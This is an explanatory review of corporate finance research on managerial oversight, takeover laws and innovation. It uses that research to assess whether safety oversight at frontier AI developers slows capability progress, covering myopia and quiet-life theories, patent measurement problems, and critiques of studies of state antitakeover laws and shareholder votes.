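# What corporate finance evidence says about whether safety oversight slows frontier AI progress

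## How oversight can slow or speed research, and how it is measured

Safety oversight at an artificial intelligence (AI) developer consists of the powers and procedures, inside or outside the company, to review, delay or stop a model's training, internal use or release because of risk. Capability progress is growth in what the developer's best models can do, whether or not the company releases them. A common objection to stronger oversight is that it slows capability progress, so a developer or country that accepts it will fall behind one that does not. The size of any slowdown is hard to observe directly because the frontier companies, which build the most capable models, are few and young and keep changing their own rules.

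Economists in corporate finance, the study of how companies raise money and who controls them, have spent four decades measuring how oversight of managers affects a company's inventions. They have studied closer monitoring by directors, the threat that an outside buyer will acquire the company and replace its managers, and laws that protect managers from either. Most of this oversight served shareholders, and it remains an open question whether the results apply to oversight on behalf of public safety.

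Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic can use several kinds of safety oversight. A release veto is the power to keep a finished model from customers. A board safety committee is a group of directors who examine decisions about risk and may question or overrule executives. In a risk report, the developer sets out which dangers it tested for, what it found and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. Outside evaluators test models or check the developer's own tests. A veto can stop work, while a risk report by itself only changes what directors, regulators and the public know. This difference between the power to stop or punish and the ability to observe matters a good deal in the economic theory.

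### Slack managers and frightened managers

Shareholders own a large company, but managers run it and know far more about its projects. *Corporate Governance and Innovation* (Sapra, Subramanian and Subramanian, 2014) uses the label "quiet life" for the view that managers who are hard to replace grow slack and avoid research because it is laborious and uncertain. On this view, takeover pressure, the threat that an outside buyer will acquire the company and replace its managers, keeps them working. A takeover defense, a law or company rule that makes a hostile acquisition harder, lets them relax. If this is right, more oversight produces more research.

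The myopia view leads to the opposite prediction. Stein (1988) argued in *Takeover Threats and Managerial Myopia* that shareholders with poor information may undervalue a company whose earnings are temporarily low, and a buyer can then acquire it for less than it is worth. Managers who fear this protect current profit and give up projects that would pay off later.

*Do Antitakeover Provisions Spur Corporate Innovation?* (Chemmanur and Tian, 2018) describes both theories, and in each the manager drifts toward routine tasks with quick and fairly certain returns, out of laziness in one and fear in the other. We therefore can't tell from a dull research record whether a company has too little oversight or too much. To find out, researchers have to observe what happens when the amount of oversight changes.

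Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, showed that myopia can persist even when investors expect it and correct for it. In his model, managers can raise this year's earnings by "borrowing" from next year's, for example by skipping a worthwhile investment. Investors cannot see the borrowing, but they assume it happens and mark earnings down accordingly. Managers keep borrowing because if one refused, investors would apply the same markdown and undervalue the company.

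The model also shows how large the effect can be. Let *r* be the return that investors require, *π* the chance of a takeover in a given period, and *α* the weight that investors put on current earnings when they forecast later ones. Managers then reject any hidden investment that returns less, per unit spent, than

(1 + *r*) / (1 − *π*) × (1 + *πα*/*r*).

With no takeover threat, this equals 1 + *r*, the right standard. In a hypothetical case with a required return of 10%, a one-in-ten chance of takeover and a weight of 0.2, the hurdle rises from 10% to about 47%, and the firm rejects projects with returns between the two.

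The damage falls on investments that outsiders cannot see, so it does not affect a new factory that investors can observe. It is also smaller where current earnings are a poor guide to the future. Stein cites start-up companies that depend on a product they have yet to develop. With *α* at zero, the hurdle in the example falls to about 22%. A young AI developer whose value rests on models it has not yet trained is more like these start-ups than like a mature manufacturer, so there is reason to expect weaker myopia there.

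The economist Michael Jensen, Stein's main opponent in the 1989 paper, saw pressure from investors as discipline and thought managers were defending their own discretion. Stein replied that discipline can remove bad projects and spare good ones only if the people applying it can tell them apart. The evidence at the time did not settle the matter. Companies cut both costs and investment after leveraged buyouts (purchases funded largely with borrowed money), and Stein pointed out that this could mean less waste, fewer good projects, or both.

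Closer monitoring can also make managers bolder. *Innovation and Institutional Ownership* (Aghion, Van Reenen and Zingales, 2013) studied more than 800 large US companies in the 1990s. Companies in which institutional investors, such as pension funds, held 10 percentage points more of the shares obtained about 7% more patents, weighted by later citations. Perhaps the institutions forced lazy managers to work, or perhaps they understood the business well enough to recognize bad luck, so managers had less to fear from a failed project.

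Aghion and colleagues used competition to separate the two explanations. Where competition is fierce, lazy managers already face the threat of bankruptcy, so monitoring by institutions should matter less if laziness is the problem and more if career risk is. They found that it mattered more. Chief executives were also less likely to lose their jobs after a fall in profits when institutions owned more of the company. Institutions may have picked companies that were already about to innovate, so the researchers also used additions to the S&P 500 share index, which push many funds to buy a stock whatever its research prospects. They still found a positive relation between institutional ownership and innovation.

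### Why exploration needs tolerance of failure

Manso (2011), *Motivating Innovation*, combines laziness and fear in one model. In each of two periods, a manager can shirk, use a known method or explore a new one. The new method initially looks worse than the known one, and the only way to learn how often it succeeds is to try it. A manager who tries it keeps using it after a success and returns to the known method after a failure.

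Suppose the known method succeeds half the time, and one success with the new method would raise its estimated chance of success to 70%. By Manso's formula, trying the new method is then worthwhile if its initial chance is at least about 42%. The company accepts a chance of success up to eight percentage points lower in the first period to gain information it can use in the second. With more periods ahead, it would accept a larger reduction.

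It is hard for owners to get the manager to do this when they cannot see which method the manager is using. A bonus for early success discourages the manager from trying the new method, since the known method produces early successes more often. The cheapest contract that gets the manager to explore pays nothing for success in the first period and rewards success in the second, including success that follows a failure. If the new method is very likely to fail at first, the contract may even pay for early failure, because failure is then a sign that the manager tried something new.

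The threat of dismissal deters shirking, but it also pushes managers toward the known method, which fails less often. If managers are more tempted to stick with the known method than to shirk, owners may do best to commit to keeping a manager even when they would prefer to fire that manager after a project fails. Managerial insulation, the protection of managers from removal, lawsuits or short-term investor pressure, can provide that commitment. In a laboratory experiment that Manso ran with a colleague, pay schemes that tolerated early failure and rewarded later success led to more innovation, which supports the theory's claim about pay.

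Close observation and patience with failure can go together. Venture capital investors hold large stakes and watch closely, yet finance a great deal of innovation. Manso explains this apparent counterexample by arguing that they reward founders late, tend to keep projects alive longer than strict efficiency would require, and give detailed feedback along the way. In his model, exploration requires timely feedback because the manager has to know whether to switch back to the established method.

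Tolerance for failure is also hard to promise credibly. Manso recounts how Bank of America set aside 25 branches for experiments and gave the team running them a target failure rate of 30%. In the first year, only 10% of the experiments failed. The team's leader explained that the team would lose acceptance within the bank if too many failed.

A simpler one-period example with invented numbers separates the two effects of dismissal. An exploratory project pays the company 100 with probability 0.3 and nothing otherwise, while a routine project pays 25 for certain. The exploratory project pays 30 on average, so shareholders who can spread their risk prefer it. The manager receives 10% of the payoff and loses the equivalent of 2 if the board dismisses them.

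With no threat of dismissal, the manager expects 3.0 from exploring and 2.5 from routine work, and so explores. Suppose the board dismisses the manager with probability *d* after a failure. Exploration fails seven times in ten, so this threat lowers the manager's expected payoff from exploring by 0.7 × 2 × *d*, or 1.4*d*. The manager still prefers exploring only if 3 − 1.4*d* exceeds 2.5, which requires *d* below about 0.36. If the board dismisses the manager after half of all failures, the manager chooses routine work, and shareholders, who keep 90% of the payoff, receive 22.5 instead of an average of 27.

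Next suppose that exploring also takes effort, which lowers the manager's payoff by 0.8, and that the board never dismisses anyone for failing. Exploration then yields the manager 2.2, less than the 2.5 from routine work, so an unwatched manager coasts. If the board catches and dismisses a coasting manager with probability *q*, coasting yields 2.5 − 2*q*, and the manager explores once *q* is above 0.15.

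| Situation | Manager's value from exploring | Manager's value from routine work | Manager explores if |
|---|---|---|---|
| No dismissal, no effort cost | 3.0 | 2.5 | always |
| Dismissal after failure, no effort cost | 3.0 − 1.4*d* | 2.5 | *d* is below 0.36 |
| Effort cost, dismissal for coasting | 2.2 | 2.5 − 2*q* | *q* is above 0.15 |
| Effort cost, both kinds of dismissal | 2.2 − 1.4*d* | 2.5 − 2*q* | *q* is above 0.15 + 0.7*d* |

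Punishing failure and checking effort have opposite effects on exploration, though people call both oversight. They also interfere with each other. If the board dismisses managers after half of all failures, it must catch coasting more than 50% of the time, instead of 15%, to get the same exploration. Boards that cannot observe effort are likely to judge managers by results, which can punish failure and discourage exploration. In theory, then, more oversight could either slow or speed research. The effect may even change direction as pressure rises, as Sapra and colleagues argue in their U-shaped theory of takeover pressure.

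### Measuring invention

The easiest measure of a company's research is what it spends, but *The Use and Misuse of Patent Data* (Lerner and Seru, 2017) lists several drawbacks. US companies have to report research spending only if it is "material", so a blank entry may mean that a company did no research or that it didn't report any. Companies usually give one figure for the whole firm rather than a figure for each product. Spending is also an input and doesn't measure what the research achieves. Between 2001 and 2011, for example, Nokia spent more than three times as much on research and development as Apple. Stein's model suggests that, because research spending has its own line in the accounts, managers who want to flatter their earnings have more reason to cut investments that are included in operating costs. Economists can't see those investments in the accounts either.

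Most studies therefore use patent data. A simple patent count gives a minor adjustment the same weight as a major discovery, so economists also add up forward citations, the references that later patents make to a given patent. Both measures are very uneven across companies. In Aghion and colleagues' sample, the average number of citation-weighted patents was 176 and the median was 7, so a few prolific firms can dominate a result.

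Patents also appear late in the data. Economists date a patent by its application, which is closer to the invention, but databases have typically included it only once the patent office has granted it, about two years later on average. A database that ends in 2006 therefore misses many inventions from 2004 and 2005. Citations take longer still, because later inventors must first obtain patents of their own. In the standard US database ending in 2006, Lerner and Seru found that the average patent from 1992 to 2006 had one third as many citations as the average patent from 1975 to 1991. Most readers unaware of the delay would mistake that for a sharp drop in quality.

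Researchers usually correct for pending applications by scaling up patent counts. Chemmanur and Tian, for instance, use earlier years to estimate the share of eventually successful applications that the patent office grants within a given time. If the share is 60% after two years and a company has 30 patents from applications filed two years ago, the corrected count is 30 / 0.6, or 50. For citations, many economists instead compare each patent's citations with those of other patents from the same year and technology.

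Lerner and Seru tested these corrections by comparing the 2006 database with records that ran to 2012, which showed the patents and citations that had been missing. Large errors remained after correction, and they were bigger for larger companies and for those that spent more on research relative to sales. Because these errors are not random, they can look like an effect of a governance reform that mainly affects large companies. Dass, Nanda and Xiao (2017), in *Truncation bias corrections in patent data*, likewise found that the existing corrections perform poorly toward the end of the 2006 data.

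The number of US patents granted each year tripled between 1975 and 2006, partly because a specialized appeals court, which Congress created in 1982, sided with patent holders more often than its predecessors had. The growth was fastest in computing and electronics, and so in states where those industries cluster. Lerner and Seru show that these shifts can affect a study's results. They found that bank deregulation had a positive effect on citations per patent over the whole period. When they split the companies by whether their state had deregulated before or after the start of 1985, the effect was strongly positive in the early group and almost equally negative in the later one.

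Two other measures cover the kind of invention a company makes and its value. An exploratory patent draws mostly on knowledge or fields new to the company, while an exploitative patent builds mostly on what the company already knows. Economists usually classify a patent by the earlier patents it cites. This split is the closest measure to Manso's distinction, but it depends on a company's history, because nearly everything a young firm does is new to it. The market value of a patent is estimated from the change in the company's share price when news of the grant arrives. This allows inventions to be compared in money, but it works only for companies with traded shares and leaves out any value investors had already anticipated. The estimate also reflects value to shareholders, including the value of blocking a competitor. None of these measures tracks AI capability well, since much of what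 a developer learns is never submitted for a patent.

### Separating cause from coincidence

Companies choose their own directors and takeover defenses, and inventive companies may choose differently from others. A simple comparison of companies with strong and weak defenses is therefore poor evidence of how those defenses affect innovation. Most of the stronger studies address this problem with one of two research designs.

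Difference-in-differences compares the change in companies affected by a law with the change in companies that were not. If firms in a state with a new takeover law go from 10 patents a year to 12, while similar firms elsewhere go from 10 to 15, subtracting the second group's gain of five from the first group's gain of two gives an estimated loss of three patents a year. Looking only at the first group would suggest that the law added two.

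The calculation is valid only if both groups would have changed equally without the law. Trends can differ widely between states. Lerner and Seru report that patenting by inventors in Delaware grew 3% between 1997 and 2000, against 15% for those in California and Massachusetts. An economist who treated Delaware as the state with the new law could have blamed the law for a large loss in patenting even if no law had been passed. To guard against this, Sapra and colleagues allow each state its own trend over time.

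Regression discontinuity compares cases just above and just below a cutoff. When shareholders vote on whether to remove a takeover defense, a company where 51% vote in favor probably resembles one where 49% do, yet only one proposal passes. Chemmanur and Tian argue that the outcome of such close votes is almost random, so a later difference in patents is likely to come from the vote itself. This assumes that nobody can control the count precisely enough to decide which side of the cutoff it falls on. Researchers check whether suspiciously many results fall just above 50%, and they repeat the analysis at false cutoffs, where no effect should appear. The comparison is cleaner than most laws allow, but it covers only companies whose shareholders were almost evenly divided, and others may respond differently.

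### Shareholder value and public safety

Even a perfect estimate from either design would cover only oversight by people trying to raise the company's value for shareholders. Safety overseers try to prevent harm, much of which would fall on people who own no shares, and they may have to accept a lower company value to do it.

The difference changes what counts as failure. In Manso's model, a project fails when it produces nothing useful. A safety committee has little reason to punish that. It is concerned with projects that work but turn out to be dangerous, so it intervenes when projects succeed. In the numerical example, without the effort cost or any dismissal, suppose that reviewers block a successful exploratory project with probability *v* and always let routine work through. The manager then expects 3 × (1 − *v*) from exploring and explores only if *v* is below about 0.17. Research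 can slow in this way even though nobody has been fired or threatened, and the studies of boards and takeovers were not designed to detect it.

Oversight might also help research. Reviewers who approve a risky project in advance might protect its manager from blame if it later goes wrong, much as informed investors seem to have done in the companies that Aghion and colleagues studied. The comparison with safety review is only an analogy.

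The two kinds of overseer would also judge the same result differently. Shareholders have usually lost something if a company invents less after a reform of its board. But when a safety committee makes a developer wait six months to train or release a dangerous model, the delay may be exactly what the committee was for. Patent counts and share prices would measure only the downside of that delay.

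## State antitakeover laws of the 1980s and 1990s

Since 1982, 43 US states have passed more than 150 laws that make hostile takeovers harder, according to Baker (2025), *State Antitakeover Provisions Don't Actually Do Much*. A takeover is hostile when the target company's board opposes it. The laws took effect at different times, mostly in the 1980s, and protected managers from removal more in some states than in others. Economists have compared companies before and after the laws to learn whether takeover pressure helps or harms research. An influential early result was that companies invented less once the pressure fell, but later work has overturned much of the evidence for it.

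### How the laws worked

A US company chooses which state to incorporate in, and that state's corporate law governs it even if its headquarters and factories are elsewhere. Between 1968 and 1981, 38 states passed a first round of takeover laws. *Institutional and Legal Context in Natural Experiments* (Karpoff and Wittry, 2018) describes these laws as extremely protective. A buyer had to file extensive disclosures with state officials, keep its offer open for long periods and submit to state review, and it risked civil and criminal penalties for mistakes. In 1982 the US Supreme Court struck down the Illinois law in *Edgar v. MITE*, which effectively ended the others.

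States then wrote narrower laws that applied only to companies incorporated there. Ohio passed the first in 1982, a control share law, under which a buyer whose stake passes a set threshold cannot vote those shares unless the other shareholders approve. Maryland followed in 1983 with a fair price law. Some buyers paid a high price for a majority of the shares and then forced out the remaining owners at a lower one, which pushed shareholders to sell early even when they would all do better by holding out. A fair price law requires the buyer to pay the remaining owners a comparable price unless the directors or a large majority of shareholders approve the deal.

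Under a business combination law, a buyer can still acquire a company's shares, but once its stake passes a threshold, it typically has to wait three to five years before merging with the company or selling off significant assets. The delay hurts most when the buyer needs the money from those sales to pay for the takeover.

A poison pill law confirms that a board may use a poison pill, a defense that makes a hostile purchase prohibitively expensive. If a hostile buyer's stake passes a preset level, every other shareholder gains the right to buy new shares at a steep discount, which shrinks the buyer's stake. Constituency laws, also called directors' duties laws, allow directors to consider employees, local communities and other groups as well as shareholders. A board can then justify refusing an offer that shareholders would like by citing the harm it would do to these other groups.

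### Why economists saw an experiment

A state antitakeover law applies to every company incorporated in that state, including many that never asked for it, whereas other takeover defenses are chosen by the company. Because legislatures passed these laws in different years, researchers could also compare companies newly covered by a law with companies in other states at the same time.

*Enjoying the Quiet Life?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2003) made this approach popular. It used data on individual plants from 1976 to 1995. Many plants are outside the state where their owner is incorporated, so the researchers could separate the effect of a takeover law from local economic conditions. After a state passed a business combination law, companies incorporated there paid their workers more, closed fewer old plants and opened fewer new ones. Productivity and profits fell. Bertrand and Mullainathan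 concluded that managers protected from takeovers preferred a quiet life and avoided difficult decisions about both expansions and closures.

They focused on business combination laws because they considered them the strictest type, and most later researchers did the same. Karpoff and Wittry count at least 78 more articles and working papers that used state takeover laws to study the effects of corporate governance, on subjects from cash holdings to employee relations.

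### Fewer patents after business combination laws

Atanassov (2013), in *Do Hostile Takeovers Stifle Innovation?*, applied the method to invention. Companies incorporated in states that passed antitakeover laws later obtained fewer patents than companies incorporated elsewhere, and received fewer citations per patent. Most of the decline came two or more years after the law. Because research takes time to produce patents, Atanassov took this delay as a sign that the laws had caused the decline. But the same delay could appear if the states were slowly diverging for reasons unrelated to takeovers.

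The estimated losses are small. The main coefficients are −0.014 for patents and −0.018 for citations per patent, each measured three years ahead on a logarithmic scale. The patent measure is the logarithm of one plus the ratio of a company's patent count to that year's average. The estimate therefore amounts to a loss of about 3% for a company with an average number of patents and about 1.5% for a company with ten times the average. The citation estimate amounts to a loss of roughly 2% for a company whose patents receive ten citations each.

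Atanassov also found that the effect was weaker at companies with large shareholders, pension fund ownership, high debt or strong product-market competition. Each of these can keep managers working hard when the threat of a takeover recedes, which fits the quiet-life view. The competition result is the reverse of what Aghion and colleagues found for institutional investors, and it suggests that the cause was managerial slack rather than fear of dismissal. The two studies covered different forms of oversight in partly different periods, and each explanation may hold for some companies.

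### A model in which moderate pressure is worst

In Sapra and colleagues' model, innovation is highest when takeover pressure is either very weak or very strong, and lowest in between. They therefore argued against looking for a single average effect.

In the model, a manager chooses between a more innovative project and a routine one. For example, a drug company can try to invent a new medicine or make a generic copy of an existing one. The new medicine has the higher expected value, but early results can change its prospects far more in either direction. Everyone later sees an interim signal, such as a trial result, and revises their estimate of the project's value. If the news is bad enough, an outside buyer may acquire the company. Stricter antitakeover laws mean the news has to be worse before a takeover happens. The innovative project is more likely to produce very bad news, so it exposes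 the company to a greater risk of takeover.

In a takeover, the buyer pays a premium over the company's value, and the manager loses the private benefits of running it. Shareholders can't dictate the manager's choice of project by contract, but they can pay the manager in restricted shares and add a payment if a takeover occurs. Under the best such contract, the manager picks the project that maximizes the expected payoff without a takeover, plus the expected takeover premium, minus the expected loss of private benefits.

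In an invented example of how this produces a U-shape, the innovative project is worth 102 and the routine one 100. A takeover brings a premium of 10 for a company with the innovative project and 5 for one with the routine project, because the innovative project's value varies more. The manager loses benefits worth 20 in either takeover.

| Takeover pressure | Chance of takeover, innovative / routine | Total for innovative project | Total for routine project | Manager's choice |
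|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2% / 0% | 101.8 | 100.0 | Innovative |
| Moderate | 35% / 5% | 98.5 | 99.25 | Routine |
| High | 60% / 55% | 96.0 | 91.75 | Innovative |

When takeover pressure is low, takeovers hardly matter and the manager chooses the better project. When pressure is moderate, the manager can avoid most of the takeover risk by choosing routine work. When pressure is high, a takeover is likely whatever the manager does, so routine work offers little protection, and the larger premium makes innovation more attractive again.

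To test this, Sapra and colleagues gave each state a score that rises with the number and severity of its antitakeover laws. From a score of zero, Delaware's before its first such law, a one-point increase was associated with 8.7% fewer patents a year and 14.9% fewer citations. Research spending relative to sales fell by 4.0% of its average. From a score of four, Indiana's score, a one-point increase was associated with 11.5% more patents, 19.1% more citations and a 12.0% rise in research spending relative to sales. By interpolation, innovation is lowest at a score of about two and returns to its level without any laws at about four.

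A state might pass a takeover law during a local downturn that also reduces patents. To check for this, they collected patents from subsidiaries and divisions outside the state of incorporation, where the law would affect inventors through the parent company but the local downturn should not. The U-shape remained. It also remained when they controlled for companies' own takeover defenses and when they left out California, Delaware and Massachusetts, which account for a large part of the sample.

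The upward half of the curve is less certain than the other half. It depends on the few states that had passed most types of law and then passed more, and on getting the order of those laws right. In the dates that Baker takes from Karpoff and Wittry, Indiana passed all five main types on the same day in March 1986. Those dates are hard to reconcile with Indiana having a score of four before it passed another law, unless the score counts later amendments or different laws.

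### What else changed at the same time

Karpoff and Wittry reviewed the legal history and found that few states allow a clean comparison of the years before and after an antitakeover law passed. Their June 2015 draft, *Institutional and political economy considerations in natural experiments*, examines Massachusetts, which passed its business combination law in July 1989. The state had already had one of the strict earlier laws from May 1976 until the Supreme Court's ruling in June 1982, and it added a control share law in July 1987. Its companies therefore had strong protection for about half of the period that a standard study treats as one of weak protection.

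Massachusetts was typical. About 90% of the companies that came under business combination laws had previously been under one of the earlier, stricter laws. Of the 36 states with business combination laws, all but Delaware and Texas already had another of the newer takeover laws or passed one at the same time.

Some companies had also asked for the laws. In July 1987 Mesa Petroleum announced plans to buy a $15 million stake in Boeing, and within two weeks Washington's legislature met in special session and passed a business combination law. Executives of the bus company Greyhound wrote Arizona's law. Karpoff and Wittry list 49 laws in 23 states that legislatures passed at least partly at the urging of particular companies. For those companies, the law was as deliberate as a defense they had adopted themselves. About 11% of the companies in a large governance database opted out of at least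 one law, so they never had the protection that researchers assumed.

Atanassov shared his data, which made an exact replication possible. The table shows the coefficient on business combination laws, with patents as the outcome, at each stage of correcting the analysis.

| Version of the analysis | Estimated effect on patents |
|---|---|
| Atanassov's original result | −0.014 |
| Only companies with an identifiable state of incorporation | −0.012 |
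| After correcting six dates and removing companies that the laws did not cover | −0.009 |
| After adding other takeover laws, court rulings and companies that lobbied | 0.000 |

The original finding lost statistical significance only in the last step, so coding mistakes explain only part of it. The original estimates also included the effects of other legal changes that coincided with business combination laws. The results for citations followed the same pattern.

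Karpoff and Wittry found two negative links in their full analysis. Patents fell sharply at the 25 companies that had lobbied for their business combination laws, with a coefficient of −0.297. Many of these companies faced takeover bids or rumors of them, and whatever made them targets may also have reduced their research. More importantly, companies in states with poison pill laws had fewer patents and fewer citations per patent. Karpoff and Wittry concluded that Atanassov could still be right that protection from takeovers reduces innovation, but only if the protection came from poison pill laws rather than business combination laws. Control share laws were associated with more citations per patent, which fits neither view, and Karpoff and Wittry had no good explanation for it.

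They also tested the standard method on 2,500 simulated datasets in which the strict earlier laws raised an invented outcome and business combination laws had no effect. The method still found a significant effect of business combination laws in 52% of the datasets, compared with the 10% expected by chance alone. The estimate was negative on average, even though the simulated effect of the earlier laws was positive.

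The published 2018 article keeps the draft's main conclusion that results from nine earlier studies, covering nine outcomes, change substantially once researchers account for the legal setting. The patent coefficients given here come from the draft. The evidence that poison pill laws were the real cause is weaker in the published version, at least for financial outcomes. Those laws were significantly linked to five of seven accounting measures, such as profits and debt, in the draft, but to only three in the published table, which Baker reproduces.

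### Whether the laws changed takeover pressure at all

Legal scholars raised a more basic objection. Around 2000, Coates argued in *The Contestability of Corporate Control* that researchers had misunderstood the poison pill. A board can adopt a pill without asking shareholders, usually within a day, while federal rules force a buyer to wait much longer. A company without a pill is therefore nearly as well protected as a company with one, because it can adopt a pill when a buyer appears. Lawyers call this latent defense a "shadow pill". Delaware's Supreme Court approved poison pills in November 1985 in *Moran v. Household International*, and about half of US listed companies are incorporated in Delaware. If Coates is right, a law that delayed mergers added almost no protection for a company that could already use a pill, the strongest defense.

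Catan and Kahan, in *The Law and Finance of Anti-Takeover Statutes* (2014), applied this argument to the statistical studies. They concluded that the standard laws do not materially increase a company's ability to resist a hostile bid, so the changes that economists measured must have had other causes. They also found serious errors in the data. Bertrand and Mullainathan had classified 331 of the 2,391 companies in Catan and Kahan's comparison sample as being in states without a relevant law. According to the published version of the critique, 152 of those companies were incorporated in states that had passed a business combination or poison pill law. The misclassified companies were also much smaller than the rest, so the errors were not just random noise.

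Karpoff and Wittry accept part of this argument but think the strong version goes too far. Directors who use a poison pill may damage their own careers, so they may hesitate even when the law permits it. A statute that protects them automatically could therefore still matter. Baker doubts this reply, because a board that relies on a statute still has to refuse the buyer's offer, and investors have as much reason to punish that refusal as one made with a pill.

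The objection is weaker outside Delaware in the late 1980s. Courts ruled against poison pills at companies from several states, including New York, New Jersey and Wisconsin, before those states passed poison pill laws, so such a law could make a real difference there. This is one reason to take Karpoff and Wittry's negative result for poison pill laws more seriously than the older results for business combination laws.

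If the legal scholars are right about the other laws, a finding of no effect would show only that these laws did not change research, not how research responds when takeover pressure changes. It would therefore not be a fair test of either the quiet-life view or the myopia view.

### Eighty studies of one experiment

Studying the same laws repeatedly creates a separate problem, and *Reusing Natural Experiments* (Heath, Ringgenberg and colleagues, 2023) uses business combination laws as a leading example. When many researchers test different outcomes against the same event, each using the usual standard of significance, false discoveries accumulate. If the laws had no effect on anything, 80 independent tests at the 5% level would still produce four significant results on average, and journals are more likely to publish significant results than null ones.

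A simple correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests, so with 80 tests a result would need a p-value below about 0.06%. Atanassov's patent estimate was significant at the 1% level, which would not be enough on its own. This correction is too strict when outcomes overlap, as profits and investment do, but judging one study in isolation is too lenient.

Baker asked whether the basic statistical method was also at fault. Most of the studies apply difference-in-differences to laws passed in different years, and the standard calculation can use companies already under a law as a comparison group for companies that come under one later. Suppose one state passes a law in 1986 and another in 1989, and each law costs a company one patent in its first year, two in its second, and so on. In 1989, companies in both states lose one more patent than they did in 1988. Subtracting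 one change from the other gives zero, although the laws are harming both groups. If the losses in the first state were growing faster, the law would appear to help.

Baker reworked Karpoff and Wittry's published analysis in three ways. The first test followed companies year by year around each law to check whether they had begun to diverge before it passed. The second compared them only with companies not already under the same kind of law. The third combined that restriction with a newer estimator that also avoids adjusting for company characteristics the law itself might have changed. The estimated effects of business combination laws largely disappeared. Poison pill laws at first seemed to be associated with more debt, higher overhead costs and perhaps lower profits, but none of these results was statistically significant in the third test.

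Baker's seven outcomes are profits, capital spending, growth in plant and equipment, growth in total assets, cash, overhead costs and debt. None of them measures patents, so the paper does not directly overturn any estimate for patents. It does weaken the case that takeover laws changed companies in general, which makes it less likely that they changed research. The final estimates are also imprecise. Without company controls, the range for the effect of poison pill laws on annual profits runs from a fall of 4.4% of assets to a rise of 1.1%, so a sizable loss is still possible. A November 2025 revision, *The Dubious Impact of State Antitakeover Provisions*, reaches the same overall conclusion.

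Baker's results also complicate Karpoff and Wittry's account. For the seven accounting outcomes, adding Karpoff and Wittry's legal controls changed the estimates by less than the margin of error, even where a significant result became insignificant. Correcting outdated records of where companies were incorporated did not remove the original effects either, and in several cases strengthened them. Examining the timing changed the results more, because it showed that many of the differences between companies had started before the laws.

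### The remaining evidence on takeover pressure

Once the analysis accounts for other legal changes, Atanassov's own data no longer support the claim that business combination laws reduced patenting. Baker's tests also give little reason to think these laws changed how companies behaved.

The evidence on poison pills is harder to dismiss, but it is mixed. In *Poison Pills in the Shadow of the Law*, Cremers, Sepe and colleagues (2024) studied poison pill laws that states passed between 1992 and 2012, after the takeover wave of the 1980s ended. The market value of affected companies rose by 4% to 5% relative to their assets, and by more at companies that did a lot of research. Innovation output also increased. Cremers, Sepe and colleagues suggest that protection let companies commit to long-term plans that outside investors undervalue, which is close to Stein's argument about myopia. They found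 no significant change in value for the laws passed from 1986 to 1990, which make up most of the poison pill laws in Karpoff and Wittry's data.

In their study, only 28% of the companies incorporated in states with poison pill laws had their headquarters in another state. This makes it hard to separate the effect of a law from local economic conditions, although the results held when they allowed for different trends in each headquarters state.

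Younge and Tong (2018), in *Competitive Pressure on the Rate and Scope of Innovation*, found that Delaware companies innovated less, and across a narrower range of technologies, after court rulings increased their takeover protection. This supports the quiet-life view, but it is uncertain how much protection such rulings add. Heron and Lie, in *The Effect of Poison Pill Adoptions and Court Rulings on Firm Entrenchment*, examined unsolicited takeover attempts from 1985 to 2009 and found that poison pills raised the price buyers paid without making takeovers less likely to succeed. Two Delaware rulings in favor of pills in 1995 did not change how companies used them.

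A U-shape could explain these conflicting signs, since the same law would help companies in one legal setting and harm them in another. A true effect near zero, with errors in both directions, could also explain them. The U-shape is a reasonable hypothesis, but only one study supports it, and neither Karpoff and Wittry nor Baker re-tested it. That study relies on the kind of comparison between states that caused problems for Atanassov.

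The laws therefore don't provide a reliable estimate of how much oversight affects innovation, or even of whether it helps or hurts. Taken at face value, the original studies would support more oversight by shareholders, because patents fell when managers gained more protection from takeovers. Atanassov estimated a fall of about 1.5% to 3%, and Sapra and colleagues estimated a fall of almost 9% for the first step up the scale. Neither figure is a sound basis for predicting what an AI developer would gain or lose if its managers became easier to replace.

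## Shareholder votes on takeover defenses, and hedge fund campaigns

State laws gave many managers protection they had not asked for, and often added little to the protection they already had. Two studies of pressure on individual companies avoid these problems but reach opposite results. When shareholders narrowly voted to remove a takeover defense, the company later applied for about half as many patents. When a hedge fund bought a stake and publicly demanded changes, the company spent less on research but produced about 15% more patents, and later inventors cited them more often. Both results could be right if the effect depends on the kind of pressure or the kind of company.

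### Votes that narrowly passed or failed

US securities rules let even small shareholders put proposals to a vote at a company's annual meeting. Some proposals ask the board to drop a takeover defense, such as a poison pill or a staggered board. Only a minority of a staggered board's directors face election each year, so a hostile buyer has to win two elections in a row to control the board.

Chemmanur and Tian collected 1,380 shareholder votes on takeover defenses from 1997 to 2006. Their main sample is the 233 votes that fell within 10 percentage points of the 50% needed to pass. They compared the later patents of companies where the proposal passed with those of companies where it failed, adjusting for year, industry and company characteristics such as size and profitability.

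A year after the vote, the logarithm of one plus the number of patents was 0.627 lower at companies where the proposal had passed. This means that one plus the number of patents was about 47% lower, so a company that would otherwise have applied for nine patents would apply for about four. The gap was similar two and three years after the vote, though less precisely estimated. Citations per patent did not clearly change for patents from the first year, but were about 15% lower for those from the second and third.

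The effect was much larger for companies that outsiders had trouble judging. Chemmanur and Tian split the sample by how much analysts disagreed in their earnings forecasts. Passing a proposal reduced patents by about 79% on the same scale when disagreement was high, but the estimate was slightly positive and not significant when it was low. This fits Stein's argument that managers cut research when investors cannot see its value.

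After firms removed a takeover defense, patents fell by about 64% in more competitive industries, while the 14% fall in less competitive ones was too small to distinguish from zero. If the threat of takeover mainly made lazy managers work harder, patents should have risen instead, especially where weak competition did little to discipline them.

### How much the close votes can prove

Treating these votes as random is most justified very near the cutoff. A company where 59% vote to remove a defense may differ from one where 41% do, for instance because its shareholders have already lost confidence in its managers. Chemmanur and Tian therefore repeated the analysis with narrower margins. The table gives their estimates for patents a year after the vote, with approximate 95% ranges calculated from the standard errors.

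| Distance from 50% | Votes | Change in log patents | Standard error | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 10 points | 233 | −0.627 | 0.194 | 63% fewer to 22% fewer |
| Within 5 points | 145 | −1.041 | 0.374 | 83% fewer to 27% fewer |
| Within 2 points | 58 | −0.528 | 0.807 | 88% fewer to nearly 3 times as many |
| Within 1 point | 40 | +0.700 | 1.000 | 72% fewer to 14 times as many |

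Among votes within two points of the cutoff, the estimate is close to the main one but not statistically significant. With only 58 votes in that range, patents would have had to fall by almost 80% to produce a significant result, so the loss of significance is weak evidence against an effect. But the finding does depend on companies further from the cutoff, which are less likely to be alike. Within one point, the estimate for the first year changes sign, but it is too imprecise to support either view.

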